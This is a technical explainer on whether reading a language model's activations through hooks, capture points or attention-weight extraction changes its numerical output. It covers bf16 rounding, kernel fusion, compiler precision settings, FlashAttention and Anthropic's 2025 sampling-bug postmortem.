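# Whether reading a neural network's internals can silently change what it computes

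## How activations are read and what counts as a change

Activation capture means copying a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, while the network runs. Researchers do this to find out how a language model arrives at its answers. Monitoring systems also use activations. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, can pick out a dangerous request with little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) mentions that Google's Gemini uses such probes.

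Both uses assume that the model computes the same thing whether or not anyone copies its activations. This property is called non-interference, and any change that capture causes in the computation is called an observer effect. Mathematically, copying a number doesn't change it, but non-interference can fail on a chip because arranging for the copy can change which arithmetic the chip does. The software may have to store a value at lower precision than it otherwise would, or swap a fast program for another that adds the same numbers in a different order. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but a language model takes its own output as input, and a tiny difference can occasionally lead to a different word.

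Few people have directly measured whether copying activations changes a model's output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did so on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. At most of the points where they copied activations, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical. The output changed when they copied the queries and keys inside the attention mechanism with the model running in a 16-bit number format. Most other evidence comes from disturbances of the same kind that don't involve copying activations, such as a change in the number of requests a chip handles at once.

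### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-0.6B. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that in the usual arrangement a vector h that enters a layer becomes

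a = h + Attention(norm(h))

h′ = a + MLP(norm(a))

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size and h′ goes on to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the last token's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. In greedy decoding the software picks the token with the highest logit. Otherwise it draws a token at random, with better odds for higher logits.

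Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it should always give the same one, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines. The main reason, according to a passage of the post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that the number of requests in a batch varies with server load.

A language model generates text in two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass. Each decode pass then produces one new token, which becomes the input to the next pass. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each value to use. Later tokens need the same keys and values, so the software stores them in a KV cache. Serving engines, the programs that run a model for many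 users, mix prefill and decode tokens from different requests in the same pass, as Blum and colleagues describe. An array captured from a busy server can therefore hold rows from several people's conversations, and the capture software has to match each row to its request.

### Ways of capturing activations

Most open models run on PyTorch, a Python library that builds a network out of nested components called modules. A user can attach a function called a hook to a module. The hook runs each time the module does and receives the module's input or output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a 2026 paper on how language models recover from corrupted text, uses a typical research set-up. It places hooks on every whole layer and on the attention part within it, and each hook clones and detaches what it receives. Cloning makes a separate copy in memory. Detaching cuts the copy off from the history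 PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, which would otherwise take up memory for as long as the copy exists.

Some libraries can return internal values directly. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, can return the hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer), the attention weights and the logits along with the generated text. Users get only the values that the library's developers chose to expose. Hooks can read more, but Yu and colleagues point out that they only capture values entering or leaving a module, so they cannot capture a value that is created and discarded inside it.

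Serving engines have their own tools for reading activations. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, has a plug-in called vLLM Hook, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM has a debugging feature that outputs internal values. Yu and colleagues wrote another tool, DMI-Lib, which inserts an operation at any chosen point in a PyTorch model. The operation copies the value at that point into a separate buffer on the GPU, the chip that runs the model, and passes the original on unchanged.

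A researcher can also leave the original run alone, save the prompt and the answer, and run them through a second copy of the model, often in a different library, to capture the activations there. Because the second copy has the whole text from the start, it can process it in one prefill pass, whereas the first copy generated the answer one decode pass at a time.

### Rounding and the order of additions

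A computer stores a fractional number in a fixed number of bits, so it rounds nearly every result to the closest number it can store. Language models mostly use three number formats.

| Format | Bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number up | Significant decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | about 7 |
| fp16 | 16 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | about 3 |
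| bf16 | 16 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 2 to 3 |

The 16-bit format bf16 has the same range as fp32 but less precision. The other 16-bit format, fp16, is more precise than bf16 but has a much smaller range. In every floating-point format, the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. For example, between 256 and 512, bf16 can store only the even integers.

Floating-point addition is not associative because each result is rounded, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). In bf16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, because the exact sum, 257, lies halfway between the storable numbers 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258. With more bits, the numbers must differ more in size before the smaller one is lost, but it can still happen. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*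 gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

In a language model, each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is typically a sum of a thousand or more products. A GPU divides that sum among many small processors and then combines the partial sums. How it divides the work determines the order of the additions, which can change the result because of rounding. According to the PyTorch 2.12 documentation, users should therefore not count on bitwise identical results from two computations that are mathematically the same. They also should not count on identical results across PyTorch releases, or between a CPU and a GPU given the same inputs.

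If the same program adds the same numbers in the same order, it gets the same bits every time. Some GPU operations let the order vary from run to run, but according to the passage that Willison quotes, they are usually absent from a language model's forward pass, the computation from input to logits. So a capture that leaves the inputs alone can change the result only by changing the format of a stored value, the order of a sum, or the program that runs the computation.

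### Kernels and fusion

A kernel is a program that carries out an operation on a GPU. In the simplest setup, each operation has its own kernel, which reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back there for the next kernel to read. Because these reads and writes are slow, engineers or compilers combine several operations into a fused kernel, which keeps the intermediate values on the chip, often in fp32 even when the model stores its activations in bf16.

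A value that exists only inside a fused kernel can't be copied until the software materialises it, that is, writes it to main memory in the model's storage format. Yu and colleagues describe each of their capture points as a barrier that forces this write. The compiler can no longer merge the operations on either side of the barrier, and a number that would have stayed in fp32 is converted to bf16 on the way. The harm comes from having to materialise the value rather than from copying it.

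At many capture points, the forward pass already writes the value to memory. Blum and colleagues found that attention scores were the only exception among the locations their system offers. vLLM and other engines compute attention with FlashAttention, a fused kernel that discards the scores as it goes. This finding covers one system and the locations its designers chose, so it may not hold for every compiler. It is consistent with the measurements on Qwen3-0.6B, where copying the residual stream left the output bitwise identical.

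### Three standards of sameness

Whether a capture "changes" the computation depends on how strict the comparison is. The strictest standard is bitwise identity, which requires every bit of every compared number to match. Yu and colleagues applied this standard. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how numerical noise affects probes, reports that a Llama model and a Qwen model each met it in fp32, with prefill activations that were bitwise identical across batch sizes. That experiment varied the batch size rather than the capture, so it is evidence about a related disturbance.

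A looser standard is equality within rounding. Write yᵢ for the logits, with capture on or off. The two runs are equal within rounding if

max |yᵢ(on) − yᵢ(off)| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering models toward particular languages, makes a check of this form compulsory. With the hooks active but the edit set to zero, the logits must match those of the plain model to a tolerance fixed beforehand, and the experiment stops if the largest deviation exceeds it. The difficulty lies in choosing ε. A generous tolerance lets real bugs through, and a very small one raises an alarm at noise that was there all along. A reasonable yardstick is the noise floor, the difference between two runs that both have capture off.

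The third standard counts only changes in the decisions that result from the numbers, such as which token the model produces or whether a monitor raises a flag. The flip rate is the share of these decisions that differ between two runs on the same inputs.

Bitwise identical logits guarantee identical tokens if any random draws are also the same, but logits that match only to within rounding error do not. If the two leading logits are 14.02 and 14.00, a shift of 0.03 in one of them can reverse their order. If they are 14 and 9, both can move by a whole unit and the model still picks the same token. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* makes a similar distinction. It calls a disturbance benign if it changes the activations but no decision, and behaviourally consequential if it changes a discrete choice and therefore the model's later input. A third category, validity failure, covers formats that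 cannot represent the activations at all. For example, fp16 cannot represent an activation of 70,000 because its largest finite value is 65,504.

All of these standards are awkward to apply to activations, because activations can't be recorded with capture off. A test of non-interference therefore has to compare the model's outputs with capture on and off and infer what happened inside, or compare one capture method with another.

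### A changed computation and a wrong record

Capturing activations can fail in two ways. It can change the computation, which is the observer effect proper, or it can record a value other than the one the model used. Either can happen without the other.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a case where hooks record activations incorrectly without changing the model's output. To save memory, some training set-ups discard activations and recompute them when needed. A hook then runs twice for a single pass, and a researcher who counts or sums the captured activations may include each one twice. The paper's solution is to have hooks record nothing during the recomputation.

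In the DMI-Lib measurements, by contrast, when a capture point forces a query or key into bf16, the model then computes with the rounded value. The record is therefore accurate for that run, but it may not match what the model would have computed with capture off. A second pass over saved text cannot affect the original answer, which already exists, but its activations come from another run, perhaps with different kernels, and are not guaranteed to equal the originals.

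Comparing outputs with capture on and off would reveal the rounded queries and keys, but not the double-counting hook or any problem with the second pass. In a safety monitor, capture that changes the computation may give users a slightly different model from the one its developers tested, whereas a wrong record means the probe is applied to numbers that played no part in the answer.

### Reading and steering

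Capture is meant to leave activations unchanged, while steering changes them on purpose, for example by adding a vector that makes the model more likely to refuse a request. The same software is often used for both. In PyTorch, a forward hook that returns nothing leaves the module's output in place, while one that returns a tensor (an array of numbers) replaces the output with that tensor. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, uses hooks that return a tensor to zero, scale, add noise to or replace chosen activations.

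Many applications both read and write activations. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 methods and list ten as representative. Three of the ten only read activations, four write them, and three write them when some condition holds. One of the conditional methods compares the activations at layer 12 with a stored direction and, if they are similar enough, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 of the same pass. It is still reasonable to require non-interference from the reading part of such a system, so that the output matches the unmodified model's whenever the condition fails.

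Steering adds something to the computation that later layers can act on, whereas a pure read adds no token to the prompt and no vector to the residual stream. The model therefore has no input from which it could detect that someone is copying its activations. If copying reduces numerical precision, later layers receive slightly different numbers, but nothing marks those numbers as the result of a capture. Because the observer effect in a neural network is only a side effect of arithmetic, the comparison with people who behave better when watched is misleading.

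### The probe effect in software

Programmers met a similar problem long before, which Gait (1985), in *A debugger for concurrent programs*, called the probe effect: a debugger may itself mask synchronisation errors, which arise when parts of a program that run side by side act in the wrong order. In Gait's own examples, the effect did not prevent the detection of deliberately planted errors. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987), in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay*, explained that adding a print statement changes the relative timing of operations in a parallel program, which can make the program execute differently. Instrumentation affects measurements of speed more directly. Malony, Reed and Wijshoff (1992), in *Performance measurement intrusion and perturbation analysis*, found that complete tracing could distort running times by more than three orders of magnitude, although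 simple models of the distortion reduced the error to below 20%. Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues (2008), in *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis*, were less optimistic about such corrections. They found that counters that added less than 1.8% to the instructions of one benchmark program changed its speed to anywhere from 0.92 to 1.15 times the original, with no trend that an analyst could subtract. In another of their experiments, a program's running time varied with the number of hardware counters they switched on because of how they selected the counters, not because of the counting itself. They made the selection through environment variables, short text settings stored in the program's memory, and a longer list of settings shifted the memory layout. When they padded the settings to a constant length, the variation almost disappeared.

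## Rounding when a captured value is written to memory

While a fused kernel runs, it keeps its intermediate values in registers, small storage locations beside the processor's arithmetic units. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes fused MLP kernels that add up products in fp32, apply the activation function while the sums are still in registers, and round to bf16 when they store the result.

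A capture point between two of those operations splits the kernel in two. The first kernel has to store the value in bf16, and the second reads it back and converts it to fp32. That conversion is exact, because fp32 can store every bf16 number, but it can't restore the digits the first kernel rounded away. Yu and colleagues call this a precision round trip.

### A worked example

Take a kernel that squares a number x and subtracts 1.015625, and let x be 1 + 2⁻⁷ = 1.0078125, the smallest bf16 number above 1. The exact square is

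x² = 1 + 2⁻⁶ + 2⁻¹⁴ = 1.01568603515625

fp32 can store this number exactly. *DTX* (2026), a design for a training chip, explains why that holds for products of bf16 numbers in general: each factor has 8 significant bits, so the product has at most 16, and fp32 has room for 24. In bf16, however, the nearest storable numbers are 1.015625 and 1.0234375. The square lies less than a hundredth of the way from the first to the second, so it rounds down to 1.015625, which is exactly the number that the kernel subtracts next.

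| | No capture | Capture splits the kernel | Kernel stores a copy and carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in fp32 | 1.01568603515625 | 1.01568603515625 | 1.01568603515625 |
| Value recorded | none | 1.015625 | 1.015625 |
| Value used in the subtraction | 1.01568603515625 | 1.015625 | 1.01568603515625 |
| Result | 0.00006103515625 | 0 | 0.00006103515625 |

The result is zero because the subtraction removes the digits that the two numbers share, leaving only the part that rounding had already discarded. Numerical analysts call this cancellation. Bf16 could have stored the correct result, 0.00006103515625 (2⁻¹⁴), exactly. The rounding changed the square by only 0.006%, while the largest relative error that one rounding to bf16 can normally cause is about 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, the unit roundoff that *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) gives for the format.

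If the next operation had been a multiplication by 3, the capture would not have changed the final result. The fp32 route gives 3.04705810546875 and the rounded route gives 3.046875, and both become 3.046875 when the kernel writes the result in bf16. The effect of a round trip in the middle of a computation can therefore disappear at the next rounding or destroy a result completely, depending on the numbers and the operations that follow.

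Comparisons between kernels don't involve capture, but they give some idea of how much precision rounding can lose. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap* compared its fused kernels with an fp32 reference in 20 configurations and found no element more than 1% off. With PyTorch's usual matrix library, between 4.5% and 11% of elements were more than 1% off, which the paper attributes to the library combining partial sums in bf16. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) measured the average error of the attention output against a 64-bit reference. The error was 0.0035 for a method that writes the attention weights to memory in bf16 and 0.00048 for one that keeps them inside the kernel.

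*Tile-Level Activation Overlap* points out that a less accurate activation doesn't necessarily produce a worse answer. But non-interference depends on whether the computation has changed, not on which version is closer to the exact mathematics.

Small numerical changes sometimes alter the text a model generates. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) tested kernels on models that run the same layers several times. Some of its fused kernels rounded once where PyTorch rounds twice and also added numbers in a different order, which changed some elements by one or two of the smallest steps the format allows. These kernels changed more answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than kernels built to be exact did. It was unclear whether they reduced accuracy, because they exceeded the paper's one-point limit on a sample of 87 questions but not on the full test.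 The experiment can't separate the effects of rounding and addition order because both changed together. Like the earlier evidence, it concerns kernels rather than capture.

### A wrong record of an unchanged computation

The last column of the table shows a different failure. A compiler can treat the copy as one more output of the fused kernel instead of splitting the kernel. The kernel then rounds the value to bf16 and writes that to memory, but continues computing with the fp32 value in its register. The model's output is bitwise identical with and without capture, so a test that compares the two would pass. But the captured value has been rounded, and anyone who recomputes the subtraction from it gets 0 where the model got 0.000061.

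The way the programmer writes the capture partly determines which failure occurs. DMI-Lib uses a custom operation that the compiler can't inspect, so the compiler has to give it a finished tensor in memory. But the compiler can fuse an ordinary copy inside compiled code with other operations.

Even after a split, the second kernel doesn't necessarily read the stored value. Compilers sometimes repeat the arithmetic in both kernels, because recomputing a simple intermediate value from its inputs can be faster than fetching it from memory. Inductor, the compiler behind PyTorch's torch.compile, uses a rule of thumb to choose between storing and recomputing. In PyTorch 2.6.0, the rule has one threshold for the number of reads and another for the number of operations. A capture adds a reader, so it could conceivably change the choice.

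The two computations of a value can give different results. *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, gives an example. A function multiplies x by a scale twice, saving the first product, then subtracts the second product from the first and takes the exponential of the difference. The difference should be zero and the result always 1, but the compiled version returned infinity.

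The cause is an instruction called a fused multiply-add (FMA), which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once, at the end. The program rounds the first product when it saves it, but the FMA keeps the second product exact until after the subtraction. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves the rounding error of the first. In fp32, neighbouring numbers around 10¹⁰ are 1,024 apart, so that error can be as large as 512, and the exponential of anything above about 89 is too large for fp32.

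The same post describes a more realistic case in softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. One kernel stored the largest score, and a second kernel recomputed the scores and subtracted the stored maximum. The difference for the largest score should have been exactly zero, but it wasn't. Since this softmax ran in fp32, recording a value in fp32 doesn't guarantee that the record matches the value the model used.

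Kernel writers can prevent the mismatch by deliberately rounding a value before using it. Modular's *reducescatter_rmsnorm* documents a kernel for models that run on several GPUs. The kernel adds up partial results from the GPUs, normalises the sum, and writes out both the sum and its normalised version. It has the sum in fp32 in its registers but rounds it to bf16 before normalising because, according to the documentation, normalising the fp32 sum "silently shifts model behavior" compared with running the steps as separate kernels. The rounding also ensures that the sum the kernel writes out, which is the residual stream, is exactly the number used in the normalisation. Without it, a researcher reading the residual stream there would get a bf16 copy of a number that the model had used in fp32.

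### Which capture points changed the output of Qwen3-0.6B

In a May 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues report how capturing values at different points affected the output of Qwen3-0.6B running on vLLM. In bf16, capturing the queries and keys changed the output. The output stayed identical when they captured the token numbers, the attention values, the result of attention before or after its final matrix multiplication, the input, middle or output of the MLP, the last normalisation, or the logits. In fp32, it stayed identical for every point they could capture, including the queries and keys. They could not capture the attention scores in either format.

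For Qwen3-0.6B, the identical fp32 outputs suggest that capturing the queries and keys changed the bf16 output through rounding alone. In an fp32 model, writing a value to memory and reading it back loses nothing, so the round trip can't change the output. Splitting a kernel can also change the order of additions, but that would probably have changed the fp32 output too. Fireworks AI, a company that serves models, describes a case from its own engineering in which the order of additions changed. Fusing a normalisation with the step that combines results from several GPUs changes how the kernel divides a vector among the GPU's threads. The threads then add different partial sums, so the computed size of the vector comes out slightly different and the kernel scales every element by a slightly different factor.

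Yu and colleagues attribute the change to disrupted fusion and leave the detailed analysis to a supplement. The architecture suggests an explanation. Qwen models normalise each query and key and then apply a rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle θ that depends on the position. A pair (q₁, q₂) becomes

q₁′ = q₁ cos θ − q₂ sin θ

q₂′ = q₁ sin θ + q₂ cos θ

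A compiler will readily fuse the normalisation with the rotation. A capture point between them would round the query to bf16 just before a step that subtracts one product from another, as in the worked example. The attention values go straight from a matrix multiplication to the attention kernel, so they are already written to memory. Most of the other harmless capture points are also next to a matrix multiplication or the attention kernel. If this explanation is right, capturing queries before the rotation should do less harm in Llama 3.1, which doesn't normalise its queries and keys.

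vLLM's documentation page *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists a hand-written kernel for this pair of steps in Qwen-like models, but vLLM leaves it off by default because it performs poorly on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The explanation could still hold, because vLLM also compiles models with Inductor, which can fuse normalisations by itself. *Sol-H3* (2026), which describes speeding up a diffusion transformer, lists the same pair as one of three groups of operations to fuse. It also notes that fusions that only rearrange data give bit-identical results, while fusions that do arithmetic may not. A capture point that splits a fusion of the first kind should therefore be harmless.

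The measurement on Qwen3-0.6B showed only whether the output changed, not by how much or how often the model chose a different token. It also covers one small model, and larger deployments use fusions that are of little use for this model. For instance, when a model runs across several of NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, vLLM by default fuses the step that combines their results with the residual addition and normalisation that follow, but only for passes with few tokens. Other fusions merge a normalisation with the conversion to 8-bit numbers in models that compute in 8 bits. A capture point that had no effect on Qwen3-0.6B could therefore break a fusion in a larger model, and might do so during decode, when a pass has few tokens, but not during a long prefill.

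### Compiler settings for extra precision

In eager execution, PyTorch computes each bf16 operation in fp32 and rounds the result to bf16 before the next one starts, so a hook on an operation's output adds no rounding. Inductor skips this rounding between the operations it fuses. According to comments in the PyTorch 2.6.0 source code, this typically brings the results closer to those of a 64-bit computation. *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, the documentation of another fusing compiler, describes the same policy of computing in fp32 throughout a fused region and rounding only at its edges.

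Inductor's emulate_precision_casts setting, which is off by default, restores the missing roundings. With it on, the kernel rounds an intermediate to bf16 whether or not anyone captures it, so a capture point between two simple operations should no longer change the result. However, the model then no longer matches the default compiled version, even with capture off. The setting also does not control the order of additions. A developer who wants capture to be harmless could leave the setting on permanently, so that the model under test and the model in use round in the same places.

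The setting still has to be switched on in 2026, as a change to PyTorch's own benchmarks shows. *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* turns it on for an image model that failed an accuracy check during fp16 training on an AMD chip. The model passed in bf16 and fp32, and in fp16 once the setting was on. The failure appeared in gradients close to zero, where, as in the worked example, a small absolute difference can make up most of the result.

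Switching to another backend, the part of PyTorch that turns a model into running code, can also change the precision. *Inconsistent precision between PyTorch's built-in backends for the same device*, another post on the developer forum, describes one matrix multiplication with fp16 inputs and an fp32 result. Eager execution and Inductor both did the arithmetic in fp32. A third backend, aot_eager, did it in fp16 and then converted the result to fp32. Programmers mostly use aot_eager to debug compilation problems, so someone who switches to it to inspect a model may be inspecting different arithmetic from what the model normally runs. According to PyTorch's documentation for version 2.14, backends may differ in both the precision and the order they use for adding numbers.

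XLA, the compiler that Google's TPU chips use, has a similar flag, xla_allow_excess_precision, that lets the compiler keep a value in fp32 where the program asks for bf16. The flag is on by default in an older copy of TensorFlow's source code, and Anthropic described the same default in 2025. A programmer who wants the extra roundings has to turn XLA's flag off and Inductor's setting on.

### Casts in hook code

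Hooks often convert activations to another format, to save space or because a probe requires it. Whether the conversion affects the model depends on where the converted tensor goes.

If a hook clones a module's output, converts the clone and returns nothing, the conversion affects only the saved values, and the model continues to use the original output. Converting bf16 to fp32 is exact but adds no information, so fp32 activations saved from a bf16 model still have only two or three significant digits. Converting fp32 to bf16 can change each number by up to about 0.4%. Converting bf16 to fp16 keeps all the digits of ordinary-sized numbers but turns very large ones into infinity, which can happen with Gemma 3.

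The model changes if the hook returns the converted tensor, which is easy to do by accident in Python. A programmer might write the hook as a lambda (a one-line function) whose body is `cache.setdefault(name, output.half())`. This stores an fp16 copy of the output, but `setdefault` also returns the stored value. A lambda returns the value of its expression, so the hook returns the fp16 copy, which replaces the original output.

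In a bf16 model, this mistake usually causes an error when a later matrix multiplication receives inputs and weights in different formats. In an fp32 model, it may cause no error. If the hook is on an MLP, PyTorch converts the fp16 update back to fp32 when adding it to the residual stream, and the run continues with an update that has lost 13 of its 24 significant bits. The logged tensor would then accurately record the altered computation. PyTorch's automatic mixed precision, which picks formats for each operation, can also hide the mistake in a bf16 model by converting the matrix multiplication's inputs and weights to the same format.

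### Anthropic's sampling bug

Anthropic's technical report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models. One of them began with a mismatch in numerical precision.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to XLA's excess-precision flag. The models computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processors work natively in fp32, and the compiler had moved some of the operations to fp32. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were comparing numbers of different precision. Sometimes they disagreed, and the token could be excluded from selection. This resembles the case of the wrong record, in which a rounded and an unrounded version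 of one value exist side by side, but here the program used both.

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision problem and removed the old workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had been hiding a second bug in approximate top-k, the operation the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For some batch sizes and model configurations, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results.

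The compiler bug was hard to diagnose because its symptoms changed depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A small program that reproduced the bug on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, so engineers could not trace users' complaints to a single cause. According to InfoQ (2025), a software news site, the compiler bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic rolled that model back on September 4 and Claude Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled back Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it could not reproduce the bug there. It then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and raised the precision of some operations.

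In this case from a large commercial service, switching on debugging tools changed what the computation did, and the engineers took longer to find the fault because of it. However, they weren't capturing activations to study the model, and the fault affected sampling, which happens after the forward pass. The wrong results came from a compiler defect and went far beyond rounding. Anthropic didn't say which debugging tools changed the symptoms, or how.

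In a controlled experiment on AMD chips, a kernel's output also depended on neighbouring operations. *ZYFA* (2026), which presents attention kernels for 8-bit numbers, also tested a kernel from AMD's AITER library by launching it 7,200 times on inputs saved from three layers of a model. Between launches the chip ran nothing, a matrix multiplication, or another attention kernel. The output differed from the first launch's 18 times, always after a matrix multiplication. Some differences were as small as the format allows, but others were clearly errors, with a relative error of up to 0.44 on the affected rows, compared with 0.028 normally. The pattern suggests a race, in which parts of the kernel occasionally finish in the wrong order. A capture operation also adds work between kernels, so it could in principle trigger a similar fault. However, the experiment didn't include a copying operation,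 and the other attention kernel never triggered the fault.

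## Reading attention weights that fast kernels never store

Because FlashAttention discards the attention weights as it runs, anyone who wants to read them has to modify the kernel, replace it, or compute the weights a second time. Replacing the kernel changes how the model rounds. In some models, it also changes the function the model computes, which can have much larger effects than rounding.

### The size of the weight matrix

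An attention layer contains several heads, often 32, which work side by side with their own queries. For the query qᵢ of token i and the key kⱼ of an earlier token j, a head computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₜ exp(sᵢₜ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of a query, vⱼ is the value of token j, and the sums run over token i and the tokens before it. The sᵢⱼ are attention scores and the pᵢⱼ are attention weights, although Blum and colleagues use "attention scores" for the pᵢⱼ. The middle line is the softmax, and it makes each token's weights add up to 1. Researchers read the weights to see which earlier tokens a head draws on, and some detectors of made-up answers use them as input.

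Storing the attention weights for a prompt of n tokens takes n² numbers per head, if the program also stores the zeros for later tokens, so doubling the prompt quadruples the memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that for 8,192 tokens at two bytes per number, one head needs 8,192² × 2 bytes, or 134 MB, and a layer with 32 heads needs 4.3 GB. A program can discard one layer's matrix before starting the next, but a user who asks for all the weights has to keep every layer's. For Qwen3-8B, *FlashAttention with Statistics* gives a total of 152 GiB for about 8,400 tokens, more than the 94 GB on the chip used in its tests.

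Decode needs far less memory because each pass has only one new query per request. With 8,192 tokens of context, the new weights take up about half a megabyte per layer, but fast kernels still discard them.

### How FlashAttention avoids storing the weights

The softmax seems to require all of a token's scores at once, since its denominator is a sum over all of them. *FlashAttention* (2022) gets around this by splitting the keys and values into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and correcting its earlier results as each block arrives. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (ℓ), and a running output (O). When a new block arrives, it computes

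m′ = max(m, largest score in the block)

ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) · ℓ + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′)

O′ = exp(m − m′) · O + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′) · vⱼ

where the sums run over the keys in the block. Subtracting the maximum stops the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor exp(m − m′) converts the old totals to the new maximum. After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ to get the attention output.

Suppose a query has four keys, in two blocks of two, with scores 1, 3, 5 and 2. After the first block, m is 3 and ℓ is 1.135. The second block raises m to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by exp(−2) and adds the new exponentials, which gives an ℓ of 1.203.

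| Key | Block | Score | Share of the sum after its own block | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Key 2 looked dominant after the first block, but its final weight works out to 0.112. The kernel could not compute that weight until it processed key 3, and by then it had already added key 2's contribution to O and discarded the score. It therefore never computes key 2's final weight, even internally.

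The method is exact in real-number arithmetic. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the original algorithm is also two to four times as fast as optimised standard attention.

The kernel usually saves one number per query, the log-sum-exp L = m + log ℓ. Another program can then recover any single weight by recomputing its score sᵢⱼ and taking exp(sᵢⱼ − Lᵢ). FlashAttention recomputes the weights this way during training to calculate gradients.

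### Asking Hugging Face Transformers for the weights

The Transformers library offers several implementations of attention. The eager implementation runs each step as a separate operation and holds the whole weight matrix in memory. The usual default is SDPA (scaled dot-product attention), a PyTorch function that chooses among several kernels, including FlashAttention. Users request the weights with the option `output_attentions=True`, and how the library handles this request under SDPA has changed over the years.

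In 2024, the library switched to eager attention automatically when a user asked to read the attention weights. According to the documentation in *[BERT] Add support for sdpa*, users should expect a warning and a slower run. The warning made many calls fail in compiled models, so gante (2025) proposed that the library fall back silently during compilation. With either version of the fallback, asking for the weights replaced the attention kernel in the model that was producing the answer.

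The version 5 code of July 2026 no longer switches to eager attention. When a program asks for attention weights, the SDPA function returns `None` in their place and logs a warning that recommends eager attention. The warning appears only once, however many calls ask for weights. The SDPA kernel still computes the output, so asking for the weights doesn't change the computation. Some releases instead raise an error when a program sets the option to return weights while SDPA is selected.

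Users who need the weights now have to choose eager attention themselves, either when loading the model or later with `set_attn_implementation()`. This changes the arithmetic in the same way the old fallback did, but the switch is visible in the user's code.

Even without such a switch, "SDPA" can refer to different computations. In July 2026, *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA when key/value head_dim > 256* (Butterfingrz and Vlasjuk) repaired a case in which PyTorch used its unfused "math" kernel for some layers of Gemma 4. That kernel stores the full score matrix, so long prompts exhausted memory even though nobody had asked for the weights. PyTorch 2.4 reports why it rejected the fused kernels only if a flag for such warnings is set.

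### Where the two paths round

Hugging Face's *Attention backends* (version 5.12.0 documentation) says that all implementations "perform the same computation". Even if they implement the same formula, they round in different places.

Eager attention in bf16 rounds the scores before the softmax, sometimes several times. Hugging Face's (2024) code for Google's Gemma 2 multiplies queries by keys, scales the result, divides it by 50, takes the hyperbolic tangent and multiplies by 50 again. Each of these five operations can round to bf16. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so one rounding can move a score by up to 0.125. Because the softmax takes exponentials, that can change the token's contribution by up to 13%. FlashAttention avoids this rounding by keeping the scores in fp32 on the chip.

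Eager attention and FlashAttention both compute the softmax in fp32. Eager attention then rounds the weights to bf16 and multiplies them by the values. For the same multiplication, FlashAttention rounds the exponentials to bf16 before dividing by their sum, ℓ, which it keeps in fp32. It also adds up the output block by block. Switching between the two therefore changes the rounding and the order of additions, so their bf16 outputs are unlikely to match bit for bit.

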